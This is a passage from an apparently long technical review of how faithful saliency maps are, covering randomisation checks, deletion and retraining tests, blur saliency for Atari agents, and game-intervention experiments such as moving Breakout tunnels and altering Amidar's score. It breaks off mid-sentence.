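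They designed tasks in which the right answer lies somewhere else. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, each with 99 per cent accuracy. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network had learned to identify, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network. A task using pairs of photographs, where only one photograph determined the label, gave similar results.

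This doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues. Training on a different task also changes the early layers, which guided backpropagation does respond to. It can therefore distinguish two networks that rely on different objects, but not two classes within one network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate useful methods, since both pass once the task is suitable.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test as a ranking. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, which tends to do badly on it, but their main argument can be checked from the formula. SSIM contains the factor

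(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and the whole factor is close to 0. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

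Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the early layers don't respond to a lake, no choice of later weights can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should not highlight the lake before or after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. By their theorem, if every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution to a randomly weighted unit is at most about 3 per cent. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, the scores for different classes stayed correlated after that layer's weights were randomised, so a map that changed completely would misdescribe such a network.

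Binder and colleagues accept the test's basic idea but recommend it only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the scoring instead. One of their revisions averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps then scored worse, which is consistent with the objection about noise. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another network, so noise seems to explain a small part of the original differences.

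Their other revision measures entropy instead of similarity. It randomises every layer and computes how much the entropy of the map's values rises, on the assumption that a random network should give a less informative map. An edge detector would score 0, and a noise generator would score 0 on average, because the entropy of their maps doesn't depend on the network's weights.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and the gradient with its sign reversed would pass just as easily. Researchers sometimes conclude more than this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes a new image classifier with built-in maps, reports low similarity after randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

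The test also does not help with off-manifold gradients. The part of a gradient normal to the data manifold can come largely from the random starting weights, as with the always-black pixel. New random weights replace that part with an unrelated one, which makes the maps less similar, and the test counts lower similarity as evidence for the method. A gradient map could therefore pass because of a component that has nothing to do with realistic images.

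### Deletion and insertion

Removal tests leave the trained network unchanged and alter the image. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes patches in the order the map ranks them, most important first, and records the network's confidence after each step. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better because it means confidence fell earlier. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a larger area is better.

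These two tests use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. In the two-pixel network from the comparison of methods, the output stays at 1 until both pixels are black, so every order gives the same curve, and the blank gradient map and DeepLIFT's even split would get the same result. Other tests also use the map's values. They remove many different sets of pixels and check whether the sum of the values in each set correlates with the change in output.

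Confidence can drop because the network has lost information it needs, or because it has received an image unlike any in its training. In the earlier example, g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) and both pixels always have the same brightness in the data, so the score on realistic inputs runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. If we start from (1, 1) and black out the first pixel, the score becomes −10, and if we black out only the second, it becomes 11, both outside that range. Blacking out both pixels gives a realistic input again, and the score falls from 1 to 0.

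The choice of test can reverse the ranking of saliency methods. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph, choosing blur to keep the images closer to realistic ones. On three ImageNet networks, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation does worse than either of those two in the randomisation test.

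### How the filler changes the verdict

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much such results depend on the experimenter's choices. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and tested seven kinds of saliency map on 116 scans. A vision transformer cuts each image into patches and uses "attention" weights to set how much the patches influence one another.

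They removed patches in four ways. Three painted over the patch with extreme black, extreme white, or the lowest brightness in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, needed no fill color because it stopped the network from attending to the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random order and for three of the methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights from every layer, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

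| Order of removal | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat a random order by 0.176. Anyone who had tested only black patches would have concluded that none of the maps was much use. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that the black patches were so unlike anything in the data that they disrupted the network wherever they were placed.

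The order of the top two methods also depended on the test, though their confidence intervals overlap. Grad-CAM scored best on insertion, and Gradient Attention Rollout scored best on deletion when only the first 30 per cent of removals counted. Some methods explain one class, while others give a single map for all classes. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, and its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random.

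The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly, so its ranking may not hold for other tasks or networks. But a weak classifier's output still depends on its input, and a sound test should measure that dependence. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled option. It avoids artificial colours and edges, though a network that never saw incomplete images in training may respond oddly to missing patches. It also can't be used on the convolutional networks in most Atari agents.

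### Retraining on the damaged images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to distinguish accuracy lost because information was removed from accuracy lost because the altered images are unfamiliar. The experimenter replaces the top-ranked pixels with a constant in every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. The new network has trained on images with these constant patches, so if its accuracy still falls, the removed pixels probably held information that the others lacked. The benchmark repeats the training five times for each method and level of removal. In a check on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the inputs had been removed, the point at which the removals reached the informative ones.

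Sixt and colleagues report that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse on the benchmark than a random ranking of the pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that on CIFAR10, with integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a relative of DeepLIFT), accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better. Guided backpropagation thus beat the plain gradient in one removal test but did worse than a random ranking in another.

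ROAR's own serious weakness is that it never tests the original network on the damaged images. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the scores come from a series of retrained models, so they reflect how well a map finds the dataset's key features more than how well it finds the features one particular model uses. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only one, removing that pixel will not lower the new network's accuracy, because the new network can learn to use the other. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed. Bordt and colleagues' pixel ranking did best in a retraining test without using the classifier at all, because a ranking can score well by finding informative pixels whether or not the original network uses them.

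The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. A map that exactly covers the strokes of a 3 leaves a hole in the shape of a 3, and a retrained network can learn to recognize the digit from the hole. A blurrier map removes a vaguer shape. This may partly explain why blurrier maps tended to score better on three image datasets in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023). Processing finished maps without using the model or the data often improved their ROAR scores, even though it could not add information about the model. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had reported the same effect when smoothing one of its own maps raised the score to Grad-CAM's level.

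Retraining also requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, which takes 120 rounds of training, and left out ImageNet for that reason. The results of retraining a game-playing agent would be even harder to interpret, because an agent that learns from altered frames may also learn to play differently and so see different positions.

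A later test, ROAD, tries to avoid unfamiliar images by filling the gaps with values that stay within the data distribution. This addresses the most obvious problem with a black square, but Song and colleagues found that ROAD also scores blurry maps higher.

With so many tests, researchers can often find one that favours their method. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, list ten faithfulness measures and show that two of them can disagree about the same set of maps. They trained a second network to produce maps that do well on the measures together. This network achieved the best overall scores, but those scores can't be independent evidence of faithfulness, because it was trained to optimise the quantity that the measures score. Sarpong and Commey note that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

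### When the test and the method share a flaw

Critics usually object that gradients depend on how a network treats unrealistic inputs, but the usual way to check a saliency map also relies on giving the network such inputs. If the map and the test are wrong in the same way, the test will confirm the map.

In the altered loan model that Anders and colleagues built, taxes are always 0.4 times income. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives income and taxes large scores that almost cancel, and gender a much smaller one. If we test this map by setting each input to zero in turn, the model's output changes by exactly those scores, because the model is linear. The map therefore passes perfectly, even though it hides the discrimination by gender. But the test relies on applicants with an income and no taxes, who do not exist in the data. If we set income and taxes to zero together, which keeps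 the applicant realistic, the output barely changes, and gender turns out to matter most.

Perturbation methods, such as the blur saliency of Greydanus and colleagues, have a similar advantage. A deletion test that blurs regions in the order a blur saliency map ranks them repeats much of the calculation that produced the map, so a good score is almost guaranteed. That score would not show that the agent depends on those regions in ordinary play, and the test would favor blur saliency in a comparison with gradients.

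Binder and colleagues observe that removal tests move towards implausible images and randomisation tests towards implausible networks. Both can still support claims about the network as a mathematical function. For example, a deletion curve correctly records what the network does when patches turn black. To support a claim about realistic inputs, the experimenter has to remove information while keeping the image realistic. For photographs, this requires another model to generate a convincing replacement, and that model makes its own errors. For an Atari game, the emulator can render the new frame instead.

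## Did the Atari experiments show that gradients leave the manifold?

The Atari experiments did not test whether gradients leave the manifold. Greydanus and colleagues gave this claim as a reason for replacing gradient maps with their own method, and their experiments were about that method. A later study disputed the claim but relied mostly on maps that are not gradients.

### Gradient maps of agents before 2018

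Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought Jacobian saliency to Atari agents. Their network splits into two streams after its convolutional layers. One stream outputs the value V of the state, and the other outputs an advantage A for each action. The network combines them into Q-values:

Q(action) = V + A(action) − the average of A over all actions

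Wang and colleagues took the gradient of V and the gradient of the highest advantage, and overlaid their absolute values on the frame in red. In the driving game Enduro, the value map highlighted the road, the score and especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was faint while the road ahead was empty, but became bright when a car was directly in front. The researchers explained that the choice of action hardly matters until a collision is near.

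The explanation is sensible, but they illustrated it with two frames and did not test it by changing the game. The advantage map also has the weakness described earlier for logits. If we add the same function of the input to every advantage, the Q-values stay the same because the average rises by the same amount, but the gradient of every advantage changes. The faint map on the empty road suggests that there was no large shift of this kind in that frame.

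In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) used Jacobian maps alongside other tools. They recorded 120,000 game states from a deep Q-network and arranged them on a flat chart so that states the network represents similarly lay close together. They also built a viewer that showed the frame and its Jacobian map for any point on the chart. In Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player rescues divers and shoots enemies, one map highlighted a diver that the agent then shot at. The researchers concluded that the agent had mistaken the diver for an enemy. In another frame, the map did not highlight the diver, and they concluded that the network had not detected it.

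They also found large gradients on the score display in several games, and claimed that the network bases its value estimates on those pixels. That would help explain why agents did badly on Breakout's second screen, which differs from the first only in the score. But on the first screen, the score and the missing bricks change together, like the two pixels in the earlier example of functions that agree on a line. The gradient shows that the network is sensitive to the digits, but not how much they matter in ordinary play. The second screen shows a high score above a full wall, so it would separate the effect of the score from that of the missing bricks. Zahavy and colleagues instead suggested training an agent without the score pixels. That would show whether an agent can manage without them, but not whether this one relied on them.

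### The claim about the manifold

In a 2017 workshop version of their paper, Greydanus and colleagues reported that gradient maps were hard to interpret when they watched them over entire games. They suggested that a gradient shows which change to the input would increase an output, and that this change may have no physical meaning. They wrote that following the gradient would "often" move the image off the manifold of realistic images, and in the 2018 version that it "tends to" do so. They made the claim while reviewing earlier methods and did not measure distance from the manifold in either version.

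Taken literally, the claim that gradients leave the manifold is almost certainly true, because nearly any direction that isn't chosen with knowledge of the game leads off it. By the earlier estimate for Pong, a random direction has only about 0.024 of its length in the tangent space. Even if an agent's gradient were ten times better aligned with the tangent space, its component normal to the manifold would still have about 97 per cent of the gradient's length.

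But a Jacobian map displays the slopes at a real frame and does not follow the gradient away from it. The claim counts against the map only if the slopes in directions normal to the manifold make the map misleading about how the agent plays. Greydanus and colleagues did not test this.

Their visual evidence was a side-by-side picture of a Jacobian map and one of their own. Greydanus (2017), in *visualize atari*, links to code for what the page calls a quick comparison, which uses a single frame of Breakout. Several choices in that code affect how the two maps look:

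- The gradient map has a value for every pixel, while the new method computes one value per patch of 5 by 5 pixels and enlarges the result, so it is bound to look smoother.
- The code squares the gradients, which makes the few largest values stand out more.
- It multiplies the maps by brightness factors set by hand: 1 and 15 for the actor's and critic's gradients, and 200 and 100 for the new maps.
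- It weights each action's gradient by that action's logit and adds the results, so the actor's gradient map does not describe any single action. Adding 5 to every logit would change this map but not the agent's play.

The comparison supports the complaint that Jacobian maps are hard to read. It can't show why.

### How blur saliency works

The new method, blur saliency, measures how much the agent's outputs change when one small region of the frame is blurred. For a frame I and a position (i, j), the altered frame is

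Φ(I, i, j) = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, made with a Gaussian blur of width 3. M is a mask that is close to 1 at (i, j) and fades towards 0 around it, following a Gaussian with a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered frame is therefore blurred near (i, j) and unchanged far away.

The actor's score at that position is half the squared distance between the logits before and after the blur:

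S(i, j) = ½ ‖logits(I) − logits(Φ)‖²

The critic's score is half the squared change in the value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities. They computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction, which took 256 blurred copies of an 80 by 80 frame. They blurred only the current frame and did not change the agent's memory of earlier frames, which its recurrent layer carries forward.

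Squaring the difference discards its sign, so the map shows that a region matters but not whether it makes an action more or less likely. Because the score uses logits, adding the same function to every logit can change the actor's map without changing how the agent plays.

Greydanus and colleagues relate their score to the gradient. The difference in logits is approximately a directional derivative, meaning the rate at which the logits change as the frame moves towards its blurred version. For a single output f and a small change d = Φ − I,

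S ≈ ½ (∇f · d)²

Here the experimenters fix the direction to be a local blur, whereas the plain gradient can point in any direction. They hypothesised that this constraint makes the maps easier to interpret.

The formula also shows that the score depends on the size of d, which varies across the frame. Blurring a large, bright object changes more of the frame than blurring a faint one, so the large, bright one can score higher even if the network is equally sensitive to both. Where the screen is a single colour, blurring changes nothing, so the score is 0 whatever the network's weights are.

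The blurring method itself must account for some of the difference in readability between blur maps and Jacobian maps. Far from any object, a blur map is blank by construction, while a Jacobian map can show speckle. Near an object, the mask spreads the score into a smooth blob. If the output responds in proportion to the change, a blur centred 10 pixels from a one-pixel ball scores about 2 per cent as much as a blur centred on the ball. A blur map would therefore look tidy even if the gradient's normal part did not make the Jacobian map harder to read.

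### Is a blurred frame any more realistic?

Pong never draws a blurred patch, so the altered frames are off-manifold too. How far off they are depends on the object. Suppose the ball is a single pixel, 1 brighter than a plain background. A blur with a standard deviation of 3, centred on the ball, reduces that difference to about 0.02 and leaves a faint smear around it. The blurred frame is then less than 0.1 away from a frame with no ball, compared with 1 for the original frame.

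Pong briefly shows frames without a ball between points, so the blurred frame is close to something the agent has seen. But the agent's memory still holds a rally in progress, and the game cannot produce a sequence in which the ball disappears for one frame in the middle of a rally.

The direction of the change is less reassuring. A tiny movement of the ball brightens one side of it and darkens the other, whereas a blur centred on the ball treats both sides alike. When we multiply the two changes pixel by pixel and add up the products, the left and right sides cancel, so the two changes are at right angles. The same holds for up and down. In the smooth approximation of Pong, blurring the ball is therefore a normal change, even though it looks much more meaningful than speckle. (The overlap is larger for a jump of a whole pixel, because the jump also removes the ball from its old position.)

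For small changes, then, a blur map relies on the same part of the gradient that the data don't determine. In practice the blur is large, so it can reveal that the network depends on an object even where the score has saturated and the gradient is therefore near zero. This advantage doesn't depend on whether the blurred image is realistic.

### What the maps appeared to reveal

Greydanus and colleagues trained each of their actor-critic agents for 40 million frames. They then watched blur maps for the three strongest agents, over three 2,000-frame episodes per agent.

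The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, the researchers had thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the saliency map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached it, and only the ball after the shot. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of actions, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

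The ball may be missing from the saliency map for a simpler reason. The agent retains information from earlier frames, so it may be able to infer the ball's position without the current one. Blurring the ball for a single frame would then have little effect, even if every move depended on the ball's position. Greydanus and colleagues say that the ball needs little attention from frame to frame because its movement is deterministic, but this doesn't show that the agent would fail against a different opponent.

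In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien before the agent fired at it, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien as the reward approached. Greydanus and colleagues interpreted this as aiming, rather than spraying shots at dense groups. In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above it. The critic's map was faint at first, but 20 frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall and kept doing so for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". Atrey and colleagues later checked that interpretation by changing the game.

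Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to look for faults in three weaker agents, which played Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro. The Ms. Pac-Man maps did not highlight the ghosts, which led the researchers to check the rewards and find that the agent was not penalized when a ghost caught it. A map can be useful in this way without being proved faithful, since the fault in the rewards was real whether or not the map was right.

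The Enduro maps highlighted distant mountains, which the researchers took to be an anchor for navigation. Wang and colleagues had attributed a bright horizon in the same game to the cars that appear there. The agents and the kinds of map differed, so both explanations may be true, but a reader could not have told from either map which one to believe.

### The test with a planted answer

In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues knew what a correct map should show. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, one for each action, and lit the pixel for an expert agent's most probable action. They then trained new agents to imitate the expert. These "overfit" agents could choose the right action from the hint pixels alone. Greydanus and colleagues trained control agents the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels.

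Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the overfit agents from the others by watching them play. The blur maps showed a clear difference in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, with the overfit agents' maps highlighting the hints.

This is the paper's best evidence that blur saliency can find something an agent uses. It is also the only case in which the paper verifies its maps, as Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. The result weighs against a strict form of the manifold objection, because the map correctly showed what the agent used even though the modified game could not draw a frame with a blurred hint pixel.

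Greydanus and colleagues did not run the test on Jacobian maps, so it doesn't show whether blur saliency is better than a gradient. A gradient might well have passed, because the hints always appear in the same place, and in Shah and colleagues' digit test, ordinary gradients marked the irrelevant block only when the digit's position varied. Moving the hints around the screen would make the test harder.

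It would also help to test directly whether the overfit agents used the hints, by lighting the wrong hint during play and checking whether the agent takes the wrong action. The difference between the overfit and control agents makes it very likely that they did, but the paper reports no such test.

### The survey

Greydanus and colleagues then asked 31 students to compare an overfit Breakout agent with a control agent. The students watched videos of both agents without maps and answered questions, then watched the same videos with blur maps and answered again. The table shows which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

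| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with blur map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The percentages correspond to 11 students choosing the sounder agent without maps and 18 choosing it with them. Many said they changed their minds because the other agent attended mainly to "the green dots". Before seeing the maps, 67.7 per cent said the overfit agent used the ball to make its decisions. Afterwards, the same percentage said it used the hint pixels.

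The maps probably helped, but the survey's design leaves some doubt about how much. Everyone saw the maps after one round of questions, and no group watched the plain videos twice. No group saw Jacobian maps either, so the survey can't show that blur maps are easier to read. Participants also only had to notice a few bright dots outside the playing area, which is easier than working out a strategy from highlights on a ball, a paddle and a wall.

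In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran a larger study at the same university. They used a simple strategy game and scored how well 124 participants, in four groups, understood the agent. Only the group that saw both saliency maps and bars showing the agent's expected rewards did significantly better than the control group.

### A defence of gradients from Breakout and Seaquest

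Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) set out to defend gradient methods in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* They trained two Q-value agents and two actor-critic agents, and one of each pair had recurrent memory. All four played Seaquest, and the two without memory also played Breakout.

The Atari experiments compared six kinds of map: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and two new variants. The first variant, G1Grad-CAM, computes Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation's rule of discarding negative signals. The second multiplies the G1Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The criteria were whether the highlights fell on recognisable objects and whether they were "stable", meaning visible on most frames of a video rather than on every fourth or fifth.

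They found the plain gradient very noisy for every agent and poorly suited to debugging. For the actor-critic agent in Breakout, the actor's gradients were invisible until multiplied by 250. Guided backpropagation gave the best and most stable maps, though it barely marked the paddle in Breakout. Grad-CAM maps were often inverted, with dark objects on a bright background, and in Seaquest they missed the oxygen bar and the collected divers.

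Some of their most convincing results concern programming errors. One Seaquest agent scored 3,000 to 3,500 points, about as much as a similar agent, so its score gave no sign of a problem. Guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic signals in the value stream, which they traced to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the two streams. In another agent, no signal came back from the upper layers, and replacing those layers fixed the problem. These findings are useful, but they don't bear on whether gradients leave the manifold, because a zero signal passed back through a layer means that something in the network is blocking it, whatever a realistic input looks like.

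The maps explained individual decisions less well. Rosynski and colleagues expected Grad-CAM to highlight the fish that the agent was avoiding or about to shoot, because the method is meant to distinguish between actions. They found no sign that Grad-CAM or G1Grad-CAM singled out what drove an action.

### Does the defence succeed?

Rosynski and colleagues conclude that physically meaningless directions do not always spoil gradients, contrary to what Greydanus and colleagues had feared. They also conclude that guided backpropagation does not act like an edge detector in game-playing agents, though Adebayo and colleagues had found that it does in image classifiers.

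The case for the first conclusion rests mainly on guided backpropagation, which isn't the gradient of anything the agent computes. Both Atari studies found that plain gradients give noisy maps. Greydanus and colleagues listed guided backpropagation among the methods that others had developed to get more meaningful maps. They did not say it was unusable, although Rosynski and colleagues suggest they did.

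The second conclusion needs a comparison between a trained agent and a randomly weighted one, which Rosynski and colleagues did not make. They judged the maps by eye. Seaquest and Breakout have bright objects on fairly plain backgrounds, so a method that partly redraws the image will highlight the fish, the submarine and the ball, as Nie and colleagues' analysis predicts. The comparison with random weights is practical for agents too, since Huber, Limmer and André (2021) made it for five perturbation methods on four Atari games in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*.

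Its absence matters most for a claim about early training. Rosynski and colleagues saved one Seaquest agent after 325 episodes, when its play was still mostly random. G1Grad-CAM already highlighted the fish and the submarine, but the agent's rewards did not show learning until about 1,500 episodes. They concluded that the map can reveal learning up to five times sooner. But an agent that had learned nothing might produce the same highlights, and they could have checked this with a map from episode 0.

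The strongest evidence for guided backpropagation is that it distinguished between objects of the same kind. Some Seaquest agents stayed at one depth and shot left and right. Guided backpropagation highlighted the fish at that depth and largely left out the others, which an edge detector would not do. Yona and Greenfeld also found that guided backpropagation can distinguish networks that rely on different objects. The claim that it is only an edge detector is therefore too strong for these agents. However, the critic's plain gradient showed the same pattern in one of them, so this evidence supports ordinary gradients as much as guided backpropagation.

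To reduce the guesswork, Beylier and colleagues add up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of 50 frames and repeat the calculation throughout training. Since the frames stay the same, any change in the totals must come from changes in the agent's weights.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

An experimenter could settle the question with an emulator in a game as simple as Pong. They would take a few hundred frames from a trained agent's ordinary play, save the game's state at each, move the ball or one paddle by a pixel, and render the new frame. The difference between the original and new frames, d, is a realistic change. If the agent takes four frames as input, the ball would have to move in all four to keep its apparent speed the same.

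A test could use the gradients of the value estimate and of the difference between two actions' logits, which cancels anything the network adds to both. Projecting each gradient onto the space spanned by the input changes the game can produce would show how much of the gradient lies in that space. The result would need to be compared with those for a random direction and for an untrained network of the same design.

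That tests the claim about the manifold. To test whether it matters, the experimenter would check whether ∇f · d predicts how much the output changes when the game moves the object. A poor prediction could be partly due to curvature, because a jump of a whole pixel is not tiny and the slope may change along the way. Averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two frames would remove that error, so comparing the average with the gradient at the original frame would show how much of the failure comes from curvature.

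The last step is to rank the objects by how much moving them changes the output, and see which maps give the same ranking. The comparison should include Jacobian, blur and guided backpropagation maps, along with a version of each from a randomly weighted network. Moving an object tests only whether its position matters, so the experimenter would also need to remove objects where the game allows it.

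Maier and colleagues have built a tool that could help. They rewrote the Atari console as a program that can pass gradients back through the game, and it reproduces every pixel of 64 games. In Space Invaders, the plain derivative of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero because the cannon's position is a whole number. When they interpolated between positions, the derivative was nonzero only on the cannon. They have not yet applied the tool to a trained agent, and an ordinary emulator is enough for whole-pixel moves.

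If the gradient predicts the effects of real moves well but most of its length is normal to the manifold, then Greydanus and colleagues were right about the geometry, and removing the normal part would fix the map. If it predicts them badly even after allowing for curvature, the part of the gradient along the manifold would be at fault too. If the gradient lies mostly along the manifold, the speckle in Jacobian maps must have some other cause.

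## Do explanations read from an agent's saliency maps hold when the game is changed?

In the few cases tested, explanations of an agent's strategy have mostly failed when researchers changed the game. Claims comparing how much two groups of agents rely on an object have held up better. A failed explanation doesn't always mean that the map was wrong, because the person reading the map adds their own assumptions.

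### What researchers had claimed

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for claims about agents that rested on saliency maps and found 46, in 11 of the papers. The table groups them by kind of map. Object saliency covers one object at a time with the background colour and measures how much the agent's output changes. Attention saliency comes from agents with a built-in mechanism that weights parts of the frame.

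| | Jacobian maps | Perturbation maps | Object maps | Attention maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Claims that explain behaviour | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Claims with a further experiment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All 46 claims treated a bright region as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with a further experiment.

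Annasamy and Sycara ran two of the three experiments. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a formation of aliens in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues ran several more games of Seaquest and found that the agent usually died from lack of oxygen, as their images had suggested. Each experiment supported the claim it tested, though researchers may be less likely to publish a test that contradicts their claim.

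Atrey and colleagues also object that some claims are unfalsifiable. Their example is the claim that a Seaquest agent mistook a diver for an enemy, since it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not "misunderstood" the diver. A more careful version could be tested by putting a diver and an enemy at the same spot in turn and comparing how often the agent fires. Atrey and colleagues recommend that every claim name the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should result.

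### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues distinguish distortions, which alter only the pixels, from two kinds of change to the game itself. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept being tested. For example, if an experimenter mirrors the wall in Breakout, the tunnel through it is still a tunnel. A "fat-hand" intervention also changes the concept, as when moving the player in a maze changes its distance to every enemy at once.

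These experiments need a game whose state an experimenter can edit. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) presents rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can pause play, move any object, and resume. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. The copies are not exact because the original source code isn't available. To check them, Tosch and colleagues trained 30 agents per game on the copies and 30 on the originals, and found similar performance in Breakout and Amidar. They could not compare scores in Space Invaders because the copy has only the first level.

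Researchers no longer need to rewrite a game to test an agent on a changed version of it. *HackAtari* (2024) offered 50 variations on 16 of the original games. A later version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), makes more than 224 variations on over 33 games by changing values in the console's memory. Most of the variations make the game simpler, so a human player should do at least as well as before. If an agent's score falls, that suggests it was relying on a shortcut.

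### Moving the Breakout tunnel

Atrey and colleagues trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar and tested three explanations. The first was that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, which is the popular reading of bright patches around a gap in the Breakout wall. They reasoned that if this were true, the bright patch should move with the tunnel.

The saliency pattern around the tunnel did not hold when the researchers moved the bricks. The tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right in the original frame, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the pattern still didn't carry over to the new tunnel. They concluded that the saliency depended on where the tunnel was, not just on whether there was one.

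This refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but the map may have been correct in every frame. Foley and colleagues had already tested the claim without using saliency maps. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short of complete. They then counted how many steps the agent took to clear that brick. The median over 30 trials ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. An agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and one trained for 50 million steps sent it to the centre column, whatever the brick layout. Foley and colleagues concluded that the agents were good at making only one specific tunnel.

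If the agent in the saliency experiment was similar, a faithful map should have been bright for a tunnel on one side and dim for its mirror image. The comparison is indirect because Foley and colleagues used a different training algorithm. Atrey and colleagues could have settled this by recording where their agent sent the ball after each change, but in this case they compared only the maps. If the agent had kept aiming at a tunnel that was dim on the map, that would be evidence against the map.

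The network's design gives no reason to expect symmetry either. A convolutional filter that responds to a pattern need not respond to its mirror image, and the fully connected layers treat each position separately. An agent that always digs on one side will rarely see a tunnel on the other during training. Breakout could draw the mirrored frame, but it may be unlike the frames the agent meets in play. The narrower claim that the agent aims at a tunnel on the right could still be true.

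### Altering the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player must travel every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, possibly because the agent used the score to guide its route. This could work because the game is deterministic and the same score tends to appear at the same stage.

Atrey and colleagues altered the score display in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at the same intervals, fixed it at one value for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. For each change, they averaged results over 50 runs and tracked the first 1,000 steps. All four changes reduced the agent's reward to some degree, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern over time.

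They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency at each step:

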